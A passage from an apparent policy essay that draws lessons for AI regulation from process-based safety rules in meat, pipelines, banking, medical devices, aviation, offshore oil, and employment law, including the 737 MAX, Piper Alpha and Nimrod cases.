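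Meat safety can improve even when plants' safety plans are flawed. Since the late 1990s, American meat plants have had to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each and keep records. The Department of Agriculture examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, mostly because the plants had not fully analysed their hazards. Yet Coglianese and Lazer report that *Salmonella* became roughly 10 to 60% less common after the rules took effect, depending on the product.

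One reason may be that the department did not rely on plans alone but also set limits for *Salmonella* and tested for it, so a plant with a well-written plan could still fail if its meat was contaminated. The National Academies observe that regulators usually combine management rules with more specific ones. An AI regulator has no laboratory test for catastrophic risk, which makes a bad plan more dangerous and harder to detect.

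The department also lacked people who could judge whether a plan was well designed. It had inspectors at every plant, but they could check only whether staff followed the plan. Officials in its two largest inspection offices thought it could take up to five more years to review the plans they already had. At that pace, an AI regulator would be reviewing models that were no longer in use.

Pipelines are a closer match for AI, because their worst accidents are rare. Since 2000, American operators have had to write programmes for finding and managing threats to their pipes. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* describes an evaluation that the Transportation Department commissioned after a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010. The evaluators found no clear evidence of the safety gains that officials had expected, and attributed improvements in safety to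 other rules, especially those on preventing damage to pipes. They qualified their statistics heavily, and when disasters are this rare, even a useful rule could have no clear effect in the data.

Inspectors struggled with the pipeline programmes too. Federal staff had a 132-page manual for reviewing the larger operators, while state inspectors, many of whom lacked training in auditing, got an 11-page form for checking that documents existed. In Canada, an audit of one company's management programmes took nearly a year. OpenAI took less time than that to replace its framework's cyber rules, pause its training and release several models.

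### Banks that calculated their own risk

Process review lets a firm judge its own risk. Banking is an unusually good test of how honestly firms do this, because anyone with the data can compare a bank's predictions with what happened.

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. Under international rules called Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. If the standard formula required €8 million of capital for €100 million of loans, a model that halved the risk weighting would cut the requirement to €4 million. Supervisors had to approve the models first.

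*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, 2022) used records of individual German loans to examine what followed. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the economists could compare loans under a bank's own model with loans the same bank still held under the standard formula. They could also compare different banks' loans to the same company.

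An earlier version of the paper reported that default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks' models had predicted. If a bank predicted a default rate of 2%, for example, the actual rate would be 2.5% to 3%. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than loans made under the standard formula, even though the banks held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. The models understated default rates by more at banks that had more to gain from it.

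The financial crisis pushed up defaults in the same years, but it does not easily explain the difference between the two groups of loans, because it affected both groups at the same bank.

A developer has a similar incentive whenever a low score on its own test lets it release a model without extra safeguards. The German result is also a problem for supporters of substantive review, because the supervisors had examined and approved the banks' methods as well as their processes, and the estimates still favoured the banks. A regulator that approved a developer's test method would have to keep checking how staff used it.

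Predictions of loan defaults are much easier to check than estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a bank predicts that 1% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year. If the prediction is right and defaults are independent, the number will usually be within about 20 of 100, so 150 defaults would show that the model was wrong. In a recession borrowers default together, so economists would need more data to check the model, but they would get it. Suppose instead that a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year when it is really 1.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% on the first figure and 86% on the second, so ten such years would hardly help anyone tell which figure was right.

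Banking regulators eventually limited how much banks could rely on their own models. Under a 2017 agreement, the risk-weighted assets a bank calculates with its own models cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard formula. This is a substantive minimum that applies however well the bank defends its models. Nobody has a standard formula for the risk of an AI model, but requiring a set number of attempts in a test would serve a small part of the same purpose.

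### Certifying the company instead of the product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews medical devices one at a time, but companies can change the software in them every few weeks. An AI regulator would face a similar problem. In 2017 the FDA chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung, for a pilot called Pre-Cert. The agency planned to assess each company first, on matters such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. Software from a company that did well would get a shorter review, or none if the risk was low, and the FDA would monitor how the software performed in use.

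The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 without putting the scheme into operation. In its final report, it mainly blamed the law. Congress had told the agency to judge devices, so it had to fit the pilot into an existing route for novel devices of low or moderate risk, which left few products to test the scheme on. It also could not limit the resulting benefits to companies in the pilot, because once it had classified a new type of device, any manufacturer could use the classification. The FDA concluded that the scheme would need new legislation.

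The pilot therefore ended without showing whether a well-run company reliably makes safe software. Even a successful trial would have left some doubt, since nine volunteers chosen by a regulator are unlikely to include careless companies. The pilot's main lesson for AI is that legislators who like Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating AI companies instead of single models have to give the regulator that power explicitly.

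In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA a different way to keep up with software changes. A manufacturer can now describe its planned changes and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The agency still reviews substance, but it reviews the method for making changes once instead of reviewing every update.

An AI regulator could similarly approve the number of attempts a model gets, how staff choose the tasks and the score that triggers extra safeguards, then let the developer apply them to each new version. This would suit small updates better than new generations of models, which may have abilities that the approved tests do not cover. Given what happened with the German banks, it would also be unwise for the regulator to approve a method and never check the results.

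### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the power to decide for itself whether an aircraft design is safe, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the technical work on its behalf. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw a unit of about 1,500 company employees. American aviation had a very good safety record under this system. Then two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

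In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software called MCAS kept pushing the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to lower speeds and let it move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Key FAA engineers did not know about the change, according to a 2021 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

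In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, investigated the approval. It found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in close contact. It also found that the FAA had not been involved enough to judge independently whether Boeing's assumptions were sound.

One of those assumptions was that pilots would recognise the fault and correct it within seconds. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did work for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

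Official reviewers disagreed about whether this was a failure of process. An advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its certification procedures. The House committee concluded that if an aircraft could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules were not good enough. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements, so the FAA had relied partly on false information when it followed its procedures.

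A regulator that relies on an AI developer's summaries could easily repeat the FAA's mistake. The developer's staff know the model best, and they may give it new tools or more training after the main safety tests, as Boeing gave MCAS more power. The regulator would have to learn of these changes and have the expertise to tell which ones mattered. This was easier in aviation than it is in AI, because aviation engineers had numerical safety targets and long records of earlier failures.

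The crashes do not prove that a regulator should do all the technical work itself. Flying had been very safe for years under delegation, and the FAA also made a serious mistake when it did its own analysis. In December 2018, after the first crash, its staff estimated that without a fix the design might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had already sent pilots a warning, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, but the second crash happened three months after the estimate.

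### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

Britain's offshore oil industry probably has the best-known system of substantive review. It grew out of the July 1988 disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform. The night crew started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died.

Piper Alpha had a permit system that should have prevented the accident, but staff did not follow it properly. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before without discovering how badly the system was working. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found such inspections so superficial that they were of little use as a test of safety.

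Britain adopted his main recommendation in regulations that took effect in 1993. Each platform's operator must write a safety case showing that it has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks to "as low as reasonably practicable". The platform cannot operate until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts the case.

That standard is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, because an operator must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose a fire wall costs £2 million and would prevent an expected £1 million of harm. Under Learned Hand's formula, the owner could leave it out, but a British operator would probably have to build it. The standard sets no fixed limit on risk, though HSE guidance generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for any worker.

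This kind of review takes skilled people. The National Academies reported that HSE's offshore division had about 125 staff for some 320 installations. The division's technical experts examine safety cases closely and often work with operators to strengthen them. American offshore inspectors mostly enforced detailed technical rules and usually spent only a few hours at each facility. When the United States began to require management systems after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, officials found that operators showed more interest in documenting their programmes than in applying them.

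The exact effect of the British system is unknown. In the 30 years after the regulations took effect, no platform in British waters had an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha, and reported oil and gas leaks fell substantially. But such disasters were already rare. If one would otherwise have happened every 25 years on average, the chance of 30 years without one would still have been about 30% (e⁻¹·² ≈ 0.30). After Piper Alpha, operators also had to fit emergency shutdown valves to their pipelines, which would have reduced the danger even without safety cases.

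HSE's acceptance of a safety case also doesn't ensure that the operator maintains its safety equipment. Between 2004 and 2007, the agency inspected nearly 100 installations and found poorly maintained safety equipment on many of them, although each needed an accepted safety case to operate.

The offshore system gives AI regulators a tested way to allocate the burden of proof. The company must convince the regulator with a safety case before it can start operating, which is close to what Anthropic recommends for the AI industry. The engineering behind the system is harder to copy. Experts understand how gas burns and how steel fails, and a platform may stand in the same place for decades, which justifies a review that takes months. The developer of a frontier model would have to write much of the safety case during training, and the regulator would have less settled science to test it against.

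### A safety case that became paperwork

An adequacy standard can also produce a document that nobody uses to identify hazards. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, which BAE Systems had prepared between 2002 and 2005 to identify such hazards.

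In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who worked on it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as a formality. They missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft.

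BAE presented the safety case as complete although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the safety case without having read BAE's reports, and the Ministry's own team accepted it.

A review of reasons would probably have caught this if the reviewer had read the file, because the explanation, in Justice White's terms, ran counter to the evidence. A reviewer needs little knowledge of aircraft to see that a case with most of its hazards unresolved does not support the conclusion that the aircraft is safe.

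The Nimrod had no equivalent of HSE. The Ministry of Defence owned and flew the aircraft and also decided whether its safety case was acceptable. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent military aviation regulator, which the Ministry set up in 2010. Google DeepMind's internal review of its safety cases has the same weakness. The assumption behind the Nimrod's safety case is even weaker for AI, because developers train new models to do things that earlier ones could not, whereas a new aircraft of a familiar type at least resembles the ones that flew safely before it.

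Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who knew the equipment. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of proof that all was well. AI developers could adopt these suggestions without waiting for a better science of risk.

### When procedures count as proof

A framework that does little can still help its author in court. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without specifying how employers should comply. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened complaint offices and ran training. Some of these measures had little effect on who was hired or promoted, which Edelman called symbolic compliance. But managers and lawyers came to treat the measures as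 evidence of compliance, and over time judges did too.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over those years, judges became more likely to treat the existence of an anti-discrimination procedure as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly, without examining whether the procedure worked. They were most likely to do so when the person suing had little power.

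In two 1998 sexual harassment cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Supreme Court gave employers a further reason to have procedures. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for a supervisor's harassment by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct it, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint system. A written policy helps a great deal, though it is not a complete defence.

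Edelman's study covers what judges wrote, so it cannot show how many of the procedures were merely symbolic. Some do work. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 private employers from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Employers made more progress when they made particular people or committees responsible for results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer might therefore be more than a symbol, but nobody has comparable data on AI companies.

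A developer's compliance with its own framework does not settle a negligence case, but Edelman's findings suggest that it may count for more in practice. A judge who cannot assess a model's hacking ability may be reassured by a published framework, an internal safety committee and a contract with outside evaluators. In a discrimination case, the plaintiff can point to figures on hiring and promotion, but someone suing an AI developer before any catastrophe has few comparable figures. The developer may also be able to show the court an Illinois auditor's finding of substantial compliance, even though the auditor did not have to assess the framework's quality.
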